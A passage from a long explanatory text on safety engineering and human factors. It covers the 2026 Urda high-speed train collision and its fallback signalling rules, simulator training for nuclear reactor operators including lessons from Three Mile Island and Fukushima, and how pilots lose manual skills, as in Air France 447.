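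Volvo later simulated the crash with its own emergency braking active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. False braking was a problem for Uber, but the company solved it by removing the protection and relying on a person who had little chance of preventing a crash.

### Train protection and its fallback

A train at high speed takes far longer to stop than a car, and its driver often cannot see far enough ahead to avoid another train. At 200 km/h, a train that brakes at 0.7 m/s² after a two-second reaction needs about 2.3 km to stop. Railways therefore divide the track into sections, called blocks, and normally allow only one train at a time into each.

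On the Madrid–Seville high-speed line, a German system called LZB enforces safe speeds. A cable between the rails carries data to and from each train. According to an engineering source in Libertad Digital's *El Gobierno avaló en 2025 reanudar la marcha a 200 Km/h* (2026), the system continuously calculates a safe speed and braking distance based on which track sections other trains occupy. This lets drivers run at 250 to 300 km/h without relying on trackside signals. If the train goes too fast, the system can apply the brakes.

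When LZB fails, trains safely stop or slow down, but getting them moving again is harder. The line then falls back on lineside signalling (BSL in Spanish rules) and a simpler protection system called ASFA, which checks trains only where they pass beacons on the track. Trains may run at up to 200 km/h under ASFA.

The fallback also replaces LZB's virtual sections with physical ones marked by beacons, as the Spanish transport minister explains in laSexta's *Los tres ejes que centran la investigación del accidente en Urda* (2026). Two trains that were in separate sections under LZB can therefore end up in the same one. ASFA can stop a train from entering an occupied section, but if two trains are already in the same section, it cannot warn either driver about the other train.

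Running on sight covers this gap. The driver goes no faster than 40 km/h, and slower in poor visibility, so that the train can stop short of anything on the track. At 40 km/h, the braking rate and reaction time used above give a stopping distance of about 110 m. Slippery rails, which played a part in the 2024 collision at Talerddig in Wales, would make it longer.

To restart a train, the controller dictates a standard message over the radio, and the driver writes it down. Spain's rulebook has a numbered form for each situation. La Voz de Galicia's *Los documentos que prueban el error en el protocolo ferroviario* (2026) describes the two relevant forms. Form LZB3 authorises the driver to continue on sight to the next station signal. Form LZB4 tells the driver to switch LZB off and on again and resume. The controller may add "at normal speed" to LZB4, but normal speed is safe only if no train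 stands ahead.

### The collision at Urda

At 08:31 on 28 October 2026, LZB failed around Urda, a station in the province of Toledo, and stopped six trains along about 63 km of line. Two were heading for Seville on the same track. The one in front, run by Iryo, carried 152 people. The one behind, an AVE run by the state operator Renfe, carried 386.

The calls in the table come from recordings described in Sur in English's *Urda accident AVE train driver received instructions to 'resume at normal speed'* (2026). The train movements come from a preliminary reconstruction in Sur in English's *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* (2026).

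| Time | Renfe train | Iryo train |
|---|---|---|
| 08:31 | The driver reports the LZB fault to the control centre at Madrid's Atocha station | |
| 08:36 | The controller orders a restart of LZB and normal speed; the driver asks "At normal speed?" and the controller answers "Yes" | |
| 08:41 | | The driver reports that she is stationary at Urda's entry signal, and receives the same order |
| 08:43 | First clear sign that the train is moving | |
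| 08:48 | | The driver reports that LZB will not restart and she is still stopped; the controller tells her to go when she can |
| 08:51 | Calculated speed of 236 km/h | |
| 08:53 | Strikes the Iryo train from behind at an estimated 160 to 200 km/h | Still stationary |

The collision killed 69 people and injured more than 200. The speeds are provisional and will have to be checked against data from the trains' recorders, because 236 km/h is above the limit for running under ASFA.

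La Voz de Galicia reports that the Renfe driver's display had already shown a target speed of zero, which in the drivers' manual means that another train occupies the track up to the next station's entry signal. The driver told the control centre, and the correct reply was form LZB3.

According to the minister, the controllers' own screen showed both trains in one section. The Iryo driver told them twice that she had not moved, the second time five minutes before the collision. By the braking figures above, a call to the Renfe driver even a minute before the impact could have allowed him to stop in time. The released recordings contain no such call.

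The lineside signals did not warn the Renfe driver either. The minister said that when controllers cleared the signal in front of the Iryo train so it could leave, the signal further back turned green instead of yellow. The Renfe driver therefore had a green light towards a train that nobody had managed to restart.

Another driver, also on an Iryo train, received the same wrong order that morning and got it corrected. The train was about 50 km away, travelling towards Madrid. According to the minister, as reported in *Toledo train crash* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026), the driver told the controller that it could not be normal running and had to be on sight. The controller replied, "Oh, yes". The Renfe driver had the same doubt but asked a question, which the controller could answer without reconsidering the order.

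### One person's error or a chain

On the day of the accident the transport minister, Óscar Puente, blamed the control centre's "inexplicable" decision to let the Renfe train resume. He said the controller was experienced, had support and had made the decision on his own initiative. Two days later, according to laSexta, Puente referred to a failure in the control centre of Adif, the state company that manages the track, without attributing it to one person's error. He resigned in early November.

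AITAT, the independent accident investigation authority, described the causes more broadly in a note dated 29 October. In the Spanish text quoted in El Español's *La AITAT despliega a técnicos aéreos y marítimos en Urda* (2026), AITAT cautiously wrote that a chain of failures, instructions and actions may have led to the collision without the necessary protective barriers acting.

English-speaking readers could easily have missed this. La Voz de Galicia's *Transportes elimina las referencias a la «cadena de averías»* (2026) found that the English version on the ministry's website left out the paragraph. Sur in English's *Spain train crash first official report* (2026) translated the sentence as though the collision would have happened if the barriers had not been in place, which nearly reverses its meaning. Bustos (2026), in *AITAT details Urda accident in first report*, translated it correctly.

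In both accounts the order was wrong, but they differ on whether it is enough to explain the deaths. An Adif instruction in force since February 2025 supports the minister's first version. It required the section ahead to be free of trains before a controller restarted a train under lineside signals. The controllers' screen showed that the section was not free.

But a second train received the same wrong order that morning, so the mistake probably came from something common to the control room, such as habit, training or confusing forms. Libertad Digital, a newspaper hostile to the government, argues that the rulebook was at fault because form LZB4 allowed either normal speed or running on sight without specifying when to use each. Adif's 2025 instruction had called for running on sight, but the government did not change the form to match. The recordings also suggest that the control room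 staff were unsure what to do. One operator told the Renfe driver to wait because "we're getting a bit confused".

The police are examining whether controllers were under pressure to keep trains moving, which can bias a decision to restart. Investigators are also checking how controllers handled earlier LZB failures. The system had failed 170 times in 2026, including 13 times on the Urda stretch. If controllers had ordered normal speed after earlier failures without incident, the order on 28 October might have seemed routine.

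The same weakness had appeared on 25 June 2024, when a high-speed train left Cuenca station past a signal at stop and the automatic protection braked it. The controller did not understand why it had stopped and authorised the driver to continue, until a colleague noticed the mistake. No other train was in the way. According to La Voz de Galicia's *La comisión de accidentes exigió sin éxito a ADIF en julio* (2026), AITAT's predecessor concluded that the only effective barrier had been the controller's visual check that the track was clear, which depended entirely on a person, and asked for technical safeguards as well. Adif rejected three of the recommendations, and the review of restart authorisations was still pending at the end of 2025.

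In early December 2026 the note of 29 October was still AITAT's only report, the line was closed, and investigators had not ruled out any cause. Only nine of the railway branch's 15 posts were filled. The final report is due within about a year of the accident. Libertad Digital's *Desaparece del sistema de Adif el primer parte de incidencia* (2026) describes a first incident log that listed faults in the radio, track circuits and power supply as well as in LZB. It also cites unnamed sources who say the log had disappeared from Adif's system. AITAT has not confirmed the log, but if it is accurate, the controllers may have had worse information than the minister suggested.

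### What makes a substitute safe

In mid-November, Spain's railway safety agency announced new rules for LZB failures, as RTVE's *La Agencia Estatal de Seguridad Ferroviaria anuncia nuevos protocolos* (2026) reports. If the section ahead is free, the train may resume at no more than 40 km/h. If it may be occupied, the train must stop and wait for an order, then proceed on sight at no more than 40 km/h.

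The old practice required the controller to be right about the track ahead. Under the new rules, a controller who is wrong sends a train towards a stationary train, but it moves slowly and its driver is looking for obstacles. Two people have to fail before a collision happens, and at 40 km/h the train has only a twenty-fifth of the energy it has at 200 km/h. The slow spindle on a machine tool works the same way. Both substitutes make an accident less likely and less harmful, whereas Uber's substitute depended entirely on a person staying alert and gave them almost no time to act.

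The new rule also removes a choice. With form LZB4, a controller under stress had to remember when normal speed was allowed. The new rule never allows it, so the controller has nothing to diagnose, much as with the stopping conditions for emergency cooling. But a train limited to 40 km/h takes 15 minutes to cover 10 km instead of 3. Repeated for several trains, that delay is the kind of burden that led the operators at Institute to bypass their interlocks, so the rule will last only if failures become less common.

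Under IEC 61511, the frequency of failures would be part of the problem. If each of the 170 LZB failures had lasted half an hour, the line would have operated under substitute rules somewhere along its length for 85 hours of the year, close to the 88 hours in the worked example. Substitute rules used about every other day need to be engineered as carefully as the system they replace.

The safety agency has also recommended that a second person approve critical orders. El Español's *Seguridad Ferroviaria impulsa la doble validación en el control del tráfico* (2026) lists the operations this covers, including passing signals at stop, working by telephone and handling train faults, and adds that controllers must keep auditable records. Adif has six months to submit a plan that includes the extra staff it will need.

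The second check will help less if both people look at the same screen and share the same assumptions. At Atocha, the operator had consulted his colleagues before giving the order. In the Halden experiments on nuclear crews, advisers seemed to understand the situation better from another room. A railway could likewise put its second controller at a separate desk and require them to find out where each train is before hearing the proposed order.

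Even a good second check misses some errors. Suppose each of the 170 failures had stopped six trains, as the one on 28 October did. Controllers would have issued about 1,000 restart orders. If they got 1 order in 100 wrong and the second person caught nine mistakes out of ten, about one wrong order would have reached a driver in ten months. At 40 km/h, that driver would have a good chance of seeing the train ahead and stopping.

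## Training reactor operators on simulators

Reactor operators cannot practise on a real leak, so they learn to handle accidents on a full-scope simulator, a working replica of their control room driven by a computer model of the plant. Many of them will never see emergency injection start for a real leak, so they learn on the simulator to leave it running.

### How a session runs

The replica control room has the same panels, gauges, alarms and written procedures as the plant. A computer model recalculates the pressures, temperatures and flows several times a second, so when an operator turns a switch, the gauges move to match. An instructor at a separate desk can insert faults, freeze the model or return it to an earlier moment. The instructor also plays the technicians elsewhere in the plant whom the crew would telephone.

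Sessions differ between plants, but one on a small leak in a pressurised water reactor might begin with the crew taking over the shift at full power, reading the log and checking the panels as it would at work. After a few minutes the instructor makes a water-level sensor read too high. The control system responds by cutting the water supply, and an operator has to notice and switch the system to manual.

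The instructor then simulates a leak. The pressure falls, the reactor scrams and injection starts. The operators first check, from memory, that the control rods have gone in, the turbine has stopped, the safety equipment has power and the injection pumps are running. If the instructor has secretly disabled the automatic start of one pump, someone should notice during these checks and start the pump by hand. The supervisor then reads the emergency procedure aloud, and the operators answer with readings.

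Eventually the crew reaches the step in the procedure for stopping the injection pumps, which is safe only once four conditions hold. The instructor can arrange for three of them to hold while the water is still too close to boiling to meet the fourth. A crew that stops the pumps at this point repeats the mistake of Three Mile Island and sees the results on the gauges.

A debriefing follows each simulator run. Mortenson and Boring, in *Performance Shaping Factors as Operator Performance Measures for Validation*, describe sessions that Idaho National Laboratory ran with a crew from the Robinson nuclear plant. The plant's own instructor directed four scenarios: a turbine start-up, a leaking steam generator tube, a rapid power reduction and a set of minor faults. After each one, the operators discussed what had happened and reran selected steps. The sessions were meant to prepare for a new turbine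 control system, but the crew treated them as routine training. The senior operator was surprised at how close the first run felt to the real plant, even though touchscreens had replaced the panels. Observers recorded the time of every action, which helps in a debriefing because people under stress often misremember the order in which they did things.

### What operators practised before 1979

The Kemeny Commission's staff found that the simulator drills Babcock & Wilcox gave to operators from Three Mile Island were simple and simulated only one failure at a time. A drill usually stopped after the immediate actions, the first few steps that operators know by heart. The company did not train operators as a crew.

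The accident at Three Mile Island involved more than one failure, and the crew made their mistakes after the immediate actions. A typical simulator drill would have ended before the point at which Edward Frederick, one of the operators, cut the high-pressure injection.

The Commission found that before the accident the simulator could not show the water level in the pressurizer rising while the reactor's pressure fell, which is what the crew saw. A longer drill on it would therefore not have helped.

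A model that allows steam only in the pressurizer can fail to show the pressurizer's level rising while the reactor system loses water. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 cubic metres of water leak out through the top of the pressurizer. In the model, the pressurizer ends up with 5 cubic metres less water, and its level drops. In a real system, the falling pressure also lets water boil elsewhere. If those bubbles take up 8 cubic metres, they push 8 cubic metres of water into the pressurizer, which ends up with 3 cubic metres more than it started with, so its level rises.

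Frank Walters had made the same assumption in his reply to Joseph Kelly. The company's engineers therefore could not have discovered their mistake from the simulator, because it was built on what they already believed. Operators who trained on it learned the same belief, and found it convincing because the simulator looked and behaved like a reactor.

The company could have found the error by replaying the Davis-Besse event on the simulator, because the simulator's gauge readings would not have matched the plant's records. The American standard for training simulators, ANSI/ANS-3.5, now includes such comparisons. Its 2009 edition added a section on testing simulators after real events.

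### The American rules on simulators

In 1987 the NRC required every plant to have access to a simulator for tests and refresher training by May 1991. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training, License Examinations* (2022), an early staff draft, explains that the usual kind is a "plant-referenced simulator", which models the systems that operators handle from one particular plant's control room and lets them use that plant's procedures. Frederick and his colleagues had trained on a simulator that the manufacturer shared among its customers.

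Applicants for an operator's licence take a written examination and an operating test. The NRC prepares and grades both using a published manual, NUREG-1021, according to eCFR's *§ 55.40 Implementation*. The operating test consists of a walk through the plant and a session that normally takes place on a simulator (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). Applicants must also show that they can work within the control-room team, according to the federal rules current in February 2026, as reprinted on the website CustomsMobile. The training that the Kemeny staff criticised had left out teamwork.

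Under a 2001 rule, the NRC lets applicants gain some of their required experience at the controls in a simulator instead of the plant. The rule also ended routine reports to the agency about uncorrected simulator faults. Plants now keep the simulator test results for four years and show them to inspectors.

Operators must then meet recurring requirements, which the industry calls requalification. The intervals below come from eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, as of August 2026.

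| Requirement | Interval |
|---|---|
| Complete a requalification programme | At most 24 months, and then the next one begins |
| Pass a comprehensive written examination | Once per programme, in practice every two years |
| Pass an operating test | Every year |
| Practise 12 listed operations and faults, including loss of coolant, loss of feedwater and loss of electrical power | Every year |
| Practise 15 others, including a failed protection channel and a faulty automatic control | Every two years |
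| Stand enough shifts to stay active | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter |
| Return after falling short | At least 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a full tour of the plant |
| Renew the licence | Every six years |

The rules set no minimum number of hours on the simulator. With NRC approval, plants may replace the list of drills with a programme based on an analysis of what their operators' jobs require. American plants typically have five or six crews and rotate them so that one is always in training. NRC inspectors aim to watch a requalification session each quarter, and an examiner reviews the results of the written and operating tests.

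eCFR's *§ 55.46 Simulation facilities* requires a simulator to give the expected response to conditions "to which the simulator has been designed to respond". That clause alone would have allowed the Babcock & Wilcox simulator, which was not designed to show boiling outside the pressurizer. But the rule also requires a simulator to be good enough for a list of drills, one of which covers the behaviour of reactor coolant at its boiling point. The list therefore includes the condition that mattered in 1979, but it cannot include conditions that nobody has anticipated.

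Engineers can easily check a simulator's ordinary operation by comparing its readings with the plant's, but no plant records exist for most accidents. The NRC accepts in its *simulator faqs* that detailed comparisons may not be practical deep in the emergency procedures. Where there are no data from a real event or a prediction, it expects experts to confirm at least that the important readings move in the right direction and that no alarm or automatic action is missing or out of place. This check would catch many programming errors, but the 1979 simulator would probably have passed it, because experts then expected the level to fall.

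The standard therefore also calls for the simulator to alert the instructor when the model passes the limits of what it can represent. This works if the designers know those limits. An operator who has practised beyond those limits has learned something false, and may be more confident than one who has not practised.

### What simulators have measured

Researchers also use simulators to count operators' mistakes, because real accidents are too rare to provide enough data. Plants' risk studies depend on estimates of how often operators will fail at a task, and an international project centred on the Halden simulator tested how accurate those estimates are. More than a dozen teams of analysts predicted how 14 licensed crews would perform in several simulated accidents before the crews went through them. The results appeared in reports between 2009 and 2014.

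One pair of scenarios involved a burst tube in a steam generator. In the ordinary version, the symptoms were clear and the crews had 20 minutes to find and isolate the damaged generator. In the harder version, a steam pipe broke first, the radiation readings that normally reveal a burst tube were missing, and the crews had 25 minutes. Later in the harder version, a relief valve stuck partly open, as at Three Mile Island, and the crews had five minutes to close the block valve behind it. For half of the crews, the panel showed the stuck valve as shut.

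| Task | Crews that missed the time limit |
|---|---|
| Isolate the damaged generator, clear symptoms | 1 of 14 |
| Isolate the damaged generator, symptoms masked | 7 of 14 |
| Close off the stuck valve, panel showing it open | 0 of 7 |
| Close off the stuck valve, panel showing it shut | 7 of 7 |

The same kind of crew, with the same training, went from almost always succeeding to always failing when one indication was wrong. This supports the suspicion that an average miss rate of 10 per cent is a poor guide to how a crew will perform when its panel is misleading. It also suggests that better training alone would not have saved Frederick's crew from the misleading light, although that crew had more than two hours rather than five minutes.

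The analysts' predictions for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more, even between teams that used the same method. Several predictions were too optimistic about the hardest actions. A plant that uses such an estimate to justify a manual action could therefore get a different answer from a different analyst.

The samples were small. If 1 crew in 14 fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 34 per cent, and if 7 in 14 fail, anywhere from 23 to 77 per cent. Missing a time limit is also a less serious failure than never finding the fault. The Halden control room used computer screens laid out differently from the crews' own panels, which may have slowed them down.

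Researchers would need about 300 attempts without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that crews fail at a task less than 1 time in 100. A plant with six crews that each ran the scenario once a year would take 50 years to make 300 attempts. Researchers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, which is the rate that the NRC's 1982 assessment assumed for the later stages of an accident.

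Databases of routine training sessions are an attempt to collect enough data to estimate how often operators make errors. The NRC developed SACADA with the South Texas Project plant, where instructors record after each scenario which training objectives the crew met and what made the unmet ones difficult. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute built HuREX from simulator records of Korean crews. Both databases break an accident down into small steps, such as reading a gauge or choosing the next procedure, and pool the results from many scenarios so that there are enough observations to estimate the error rate for a step.

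Those error rates suit the tasks they come from, but they should not be used to estimate the chance that a crew misunderstands an accident, because the errors in a misunderstanding are not independent. At Three Mile Island, the operators could read every gauge correctly at each step and still conclude that the reactor was full of water. Multiplying small error rates would have made that outcome look almost impossible.

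### Fukushima's isolation condenser

Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had a cooling system that needed no pumps. In each of its two isolation condensers, steam from the reactor rose into tubes that ran through a tank of water, condensed, and flowed back to the reactor by gravity. Operators could start or stop a condenser with one valve in its return pipe. According to the official investigations, they had hardly ever used the system.

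| Time, 11 March 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:46 | The earthquake strikes, and the reactor scrams |
| 14:52 | Rising pressure starts both condensers automatically |
| 15:03 | Operators stop both, because the reactor is cooling faster than its limit of 55°C an hour |
| 15:17 to 15:34 | They start and stop one condenser three times to control the pressure |
| About 15:37 | The tsunami floods the plant's power supplies; the panels soon go dark |
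| 18:18 | A few indicator lights return; operators open the valves of one condenser and see steam outside |
| 18:25 | The steam stops, and they close the return valve, fearing that the tank is empty |
| 21:30 | They open it again |

The operators overrode a safety system when they stopped the condensers at 15:03, and the procedures allowed it. The cooling limit protects the steel of the reactor vessel from sudden temperature changes, the operators had a reading to go by, and they could restart the system with a switch. The decision was reasonable by any rule the designers had written. They then lost the use of the switch while the return valve happened to be closed, so they could not undo the decision.

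Leaving the valve open might not have saved the reactor. The condensers had a circuit that closed the valves if it detected a broken pipe. As a precaution, the circuit was designed to respond to a loss of its own power as if a pipe had broken. When the batteries flooded, it signaled the valves to close, although the pipes were probably sound. This design was fail-safe only against a leak, and a reactor that had lost every other means of cooling needed the valves to stay open.

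The Japanese government's investigation committee criticised both the control room and the plant's emergency centre for not recognising this. Managers in the emergency centre believed for hours that a condenser was working. Staff who looked for steam from the building's vents in the afternoon saw only a little. Nobody recognised it as a bad sign, although a condenser at full strength gives off a loud, heavy stream of steam. According to the owner's later analysis, fuel damage began shortly before 19:00.

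A simulator could have helped with part of this. An instructor can switch off every gauge, cut the batteries, and ask the crew to work out each valve's position from the wiring diagrams. Training in Japan had generally assumed that the batteries and instruments would keep working. The American list of yearly drills includes loss of electrical power but does not specify how much power the crew must lose.

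Operators cannot learn how the condenser's steam looks and sounds from a replica of the control room, because the steam is outside. The best way for them to learn this is to run the real condenser occasionally, with somebody standing outside. Such a test would also have made the operators less likely to mistake a wisp of steam for a sign that the condenser was working.

### Emergencies that everyone expects

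Crews know that something will go wrong in a simulator session, but an emergency in the plant may come after a thousand quiet shifts. In the laboratory study of road scenes, people missed rare hazards far more often than frequent ones, so crews probably react more slowly in the plant than on a simulator. The failure rates measured at Halden are therefore likely to be lower than those in real plants.

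Nearly every safety action on a simulator responds to a real emergency, whereas most at the plant may be unnecessary. Regular simulator sessions therefore teach operators to expect that a safety action is needed. This can do some good, because operators who learned only from the plant would come to distrust the injection pumps. The bias is useful for a system that does little harm when it acts needlessly, but it would be bad for automatic depressurisation during a failed shutdown.

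Instructors can keep crews from guessing by mixing sessions in which the signal is false and the reactor is healthy with sessions in which a real leak looks like a faulty sensor. They should grade crews by the same standard in both, on whether they read the conditions and respond appropriately. Praising a crew that stopped a safety system early and happened to be right would encourage crews to do the same during a real leak.

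### Reactors with fewer operators

Developers of small reactors want each crew to run several units at once or, in some cases, to have little role in safety. In 2021 the NRC accepted a plan by NuScale, an American developer, for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. NuScale justified the plan partly with simulator trials and partly because its reactors are designed to shut down and cool themselves without anyone's help.

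In March 2026 the NRC unveiled Part 53, a licensing framework open to any type of reactor (NEI Magazine, 2026). At some plants it allows "generally licensed" operators. The plant's owner trains and examines these operators under NRC rules, and the agency does not license each one. Their simulators must still be good enough for them to learn and demonstrate the skills they need (eCFR). Refresher programmes for individually licensed operators still last at most 24 months (eCFR).

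The existing rules may also loosen. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision that would, among other changes, add flexibility in licensing control-room staff, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). NRC staff had linked the revision to Part 55, which contains the licensing and simulator rules, in *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026).

A smaller crew has fewer people to notice a colleague's mistake, and a single operator has nobody in the room to ask why the level is rising when the pressure is falling. If the plant can stay safe for days without operator action, the most dangerous thing that operator can do is interfere, so the conditions for stopping a safety system become more important as the crew shrinks. The isolation condenser also needed no pumps, but it still depended on valves that people and circuits could close.

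The simulators for these plants may also have no real plant to be checked against. The NRC's definition allows the reference plant to be unbuilt, in which case engineers can compare the simulator only with predictions. The NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* lets the company decide when its simulator is ready, normally after tests like those in ANSI/ANS-3.5 and before an NRC inspection. If the same engineers produce the predictions and the simulator, the two can agree and both be wrong, as in 1979. The remedy is to compare the simulator with the plant as soon as the plant runs, and to retrain the operators wherever the two differ.

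The NRC proposed in April 2026 to endorse the 2018 edition of that standard in an updated guide, which plants would generally not have to follow, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Guide for Nuclear Plant Operator Training Simulators* (2026).

The NRC has proposed a separate framework, Part 57, for the smallest reactors. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026) lists remote and autonomous operation among the subjects on which the agency sought comment. Simulator training for remote operators could be unusually realistic, since a remote control room, like a simulator, would show the reactor only on a screen. But remote operators could not check the plant in person, for example by going outside to look for steam.

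## Training pilots and train drivers to take over

A reactor crew can usually leave the safety systems running while it reads a procedure, but a pilot or train driver may have to take over within seconds and do by hand what the automation has been doing for hours or months.

### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why taking over is hard even for experts. Designers automate a task partly because they think operators are unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the rare and difficult ones. Operators also lose the daily practice that would have prepared them for those tasks.

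Without practice, operators lose their finer control skills first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and the process swings around the target. An expert who has spent a year watching the automation may control the process like a beginner. If it swings, the expert cannot easily tell whether the cause is faulty equipment or their own poor timing. Takeovers usually happen when something has gone wrong, so the person taking over needs more skill than usual and fewer other demands on their attention.

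Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and watching the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on operators who had learned their skills by running plants by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at the moment. Those who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who must act at once has no time to do this.

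Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic system. For somewhat slower failures, operators could practise a response until it was automatic, which would give them time to work out what was wrong. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should also teach general strategies. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely requires manual intervention, may require the most spending on training.

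The paper is short and deals mainly with process plants. It has no measurements of how fast skills fade or how much practice would preserve them. Experiments on pilots have since provided some of these measurements.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, with 228 people aboard, when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. The times below are in UTC and come from the final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority.

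| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 02:10:16 | The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 02:10:36 | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling |
| About 02:11:06 | All three speed displays agree again |
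| About 02:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 02:14:28 | The recording ends at impact |

The original fault lasted about a minute, and the aircraft was flyable throughout. It would have stayed nearly level without any pull on the stick and needed only small corrections to keep the wings level. Instead, the pilot flying made large side-to-side stick movements and raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

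Both co-pilots had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. They noticed the loss of speed readings within 11 seconds, but neither called for the procedure. BEA found that they had not practised it, or any manual flying, at high altitude. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, when they expected the warning and had a response ready. The margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller at cruising altitude. The pilot flying responded to the stall warning with full thrust and a nose-up angle of about 12 degrees, which resembled the procedure for a warning just after take-off.

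The stall warning then became misleading. It was designed to stop when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he reacted by pulling back, and the warning stopped.

Normal work had given him little chance to practise flying by hand. In the previous six months he had flown 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Ten minutes of hand flying around each take-off and landing would total less than 6 hours, or about 1.5 per cent of his flying time, all of it near the ground.

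However, other crews had also lost their airspeed readings in cruise and failed to apply the procedure, yet they kept control, so poor training cannot explain the whole accident. BEA thought the surprise mattered too. The aircraft's safety assessment assumed that pilots would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. On this flight the crew did not steady it, which made the fault harder to diagnose, so both defences failed.

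### Which flying skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested how much manual flying skill airline pilots lose by supervising automation. Sixteen pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator on autopilot, by hand with the flight director (a pair of bars on the display that show which way to steer), and by hand without it, known as flying on "raw data". According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers counted the tasks in which a pilot strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course.

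The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*), deciding which navigation step came next and recognising failed instruments. Those who said their minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

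A larger study found that hand-flying skill also fades. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand using raw data, and measured how far they strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did.

The two results are compatible, because a pilot can deviate further from the ideal path than before without making an error large enough to count as significant in the 747 experiment. The comparison of long-haul and short-haul pilots has a weakness, because the airline had not assigned pilots to the two groups at random. Neither study covered hand flying at high altitude, the skill that the crew of Air France 447 lacked.

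The studies suggest that hand flying on ordinary flights is useful but incomplete practice. A pilot who steers by hand while following the flight director practises the movements but leaves much of the thinking to the computer. On Air France 447 the flight director's bars disappeared and reappeared several times, and BEA suspected that they encouraged the pilot flying to keep the nose up.

### Experiments with surprise

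Pilots often know what will go wrong in a simulator test, because airlines use the same few emergencies each time. In an experiment published in 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots on three familiar emergencies: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded very well when the emergencies were presented as they usually are in training. When the emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot. Some of the pilots had learned to use their skills only in response to the cues of a test.

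In a 2017 study, Landman and colleagues had twenty airline pilots practise recovering from a stall and then perform the recovery twice, once when they expected the stall and once when they did not. The pilots followed the steps less closely when the stall surprised them, so recent practice was not enough to protect them from the effect of surprise.

In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues then gave ten pilots varied, unpredictable practice in responding to control problems. Another ten practised the same responses in a predictable, unvaried way. When all 20 faced a surprise in the simulator, the pilots with varied training coped better.

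This is the most direct evidence that airlines should vary their scenarios, but it comes from 20 people. The experiment also did not show whether the advantage would last until a real emergency months or years later. Still, varied practice costs little, because an airline that already runs simulator sessions can change the order and timing of faults without buying equipment.

Pilots can also be taught to handle the surprise itself. Landman and colleagues later tested a short routine in which pilots calm down, observe, outline the problem and then lead. Pilots who had learned it made better decisions, but some were slower to deal with the most urgent problem. Pilots therefore have to take the first action needed to keep the aircraft safe before they start the routine. If a crew loses its airspeed readings in cruise, that action is to hold a normal nose angle and engine power.

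### Upset training and better simulators

An upset is an unintended departure from the normal range of attitudes or speeds, such as a stall or a steep roll. BEA recommended that European regulators require regular practice in flying by hand near the stall and in stall recovery, including at high altitude. American rules were already changing because of another crash, near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, in which an airline captain responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up and 50 people died.

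In 2013 the FAA ordered US airlines to teach recovery from full stalls and upsets in simulators, as well as hand flying with unreliable airspeed. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply. Since December 2019, pilots training for airline work in the European Union have also had to take an upset course with at least three hours in a real aeroplane. Many older stall exercises rewarded pilots for losing as little height as possible, which encouraged them to add power and hold the nose up. Pilots now learn to lower the nose first, because that ends the stall.

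The simulators had to change too. Most had flight data only up to about the start of a stall, so beyond that point they could behave unlike the aircraft. Under standards that the FAA adopted in 2016, a simulator for full-stall training needs a model that works to at least 10 degrees beyond the stalling angle of attack. This is enough to practise a prompt recovery, but it would not reproduce the last three minutes of Air France 447, when the angle of attack stayed above 35 degrees.

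Unrealistic exercises can contribute to accidents. In 2001, an American Airlines Airbus A300 flew into the turbulent wake of another aircraft after leaving New York. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals hard from side to side until the tail fin broke off, and 265 people died. The NTSB found that the airline's upset training had contributed. In one exercise, the simulator briefly suppressed the effect of the controls so that the aircraft would roll further. Like the reactor simulator that could not show boiling, the exercise gave a convincing but false picture of the real machine, and it could have taught pilots that a wake demanded violent corrections.

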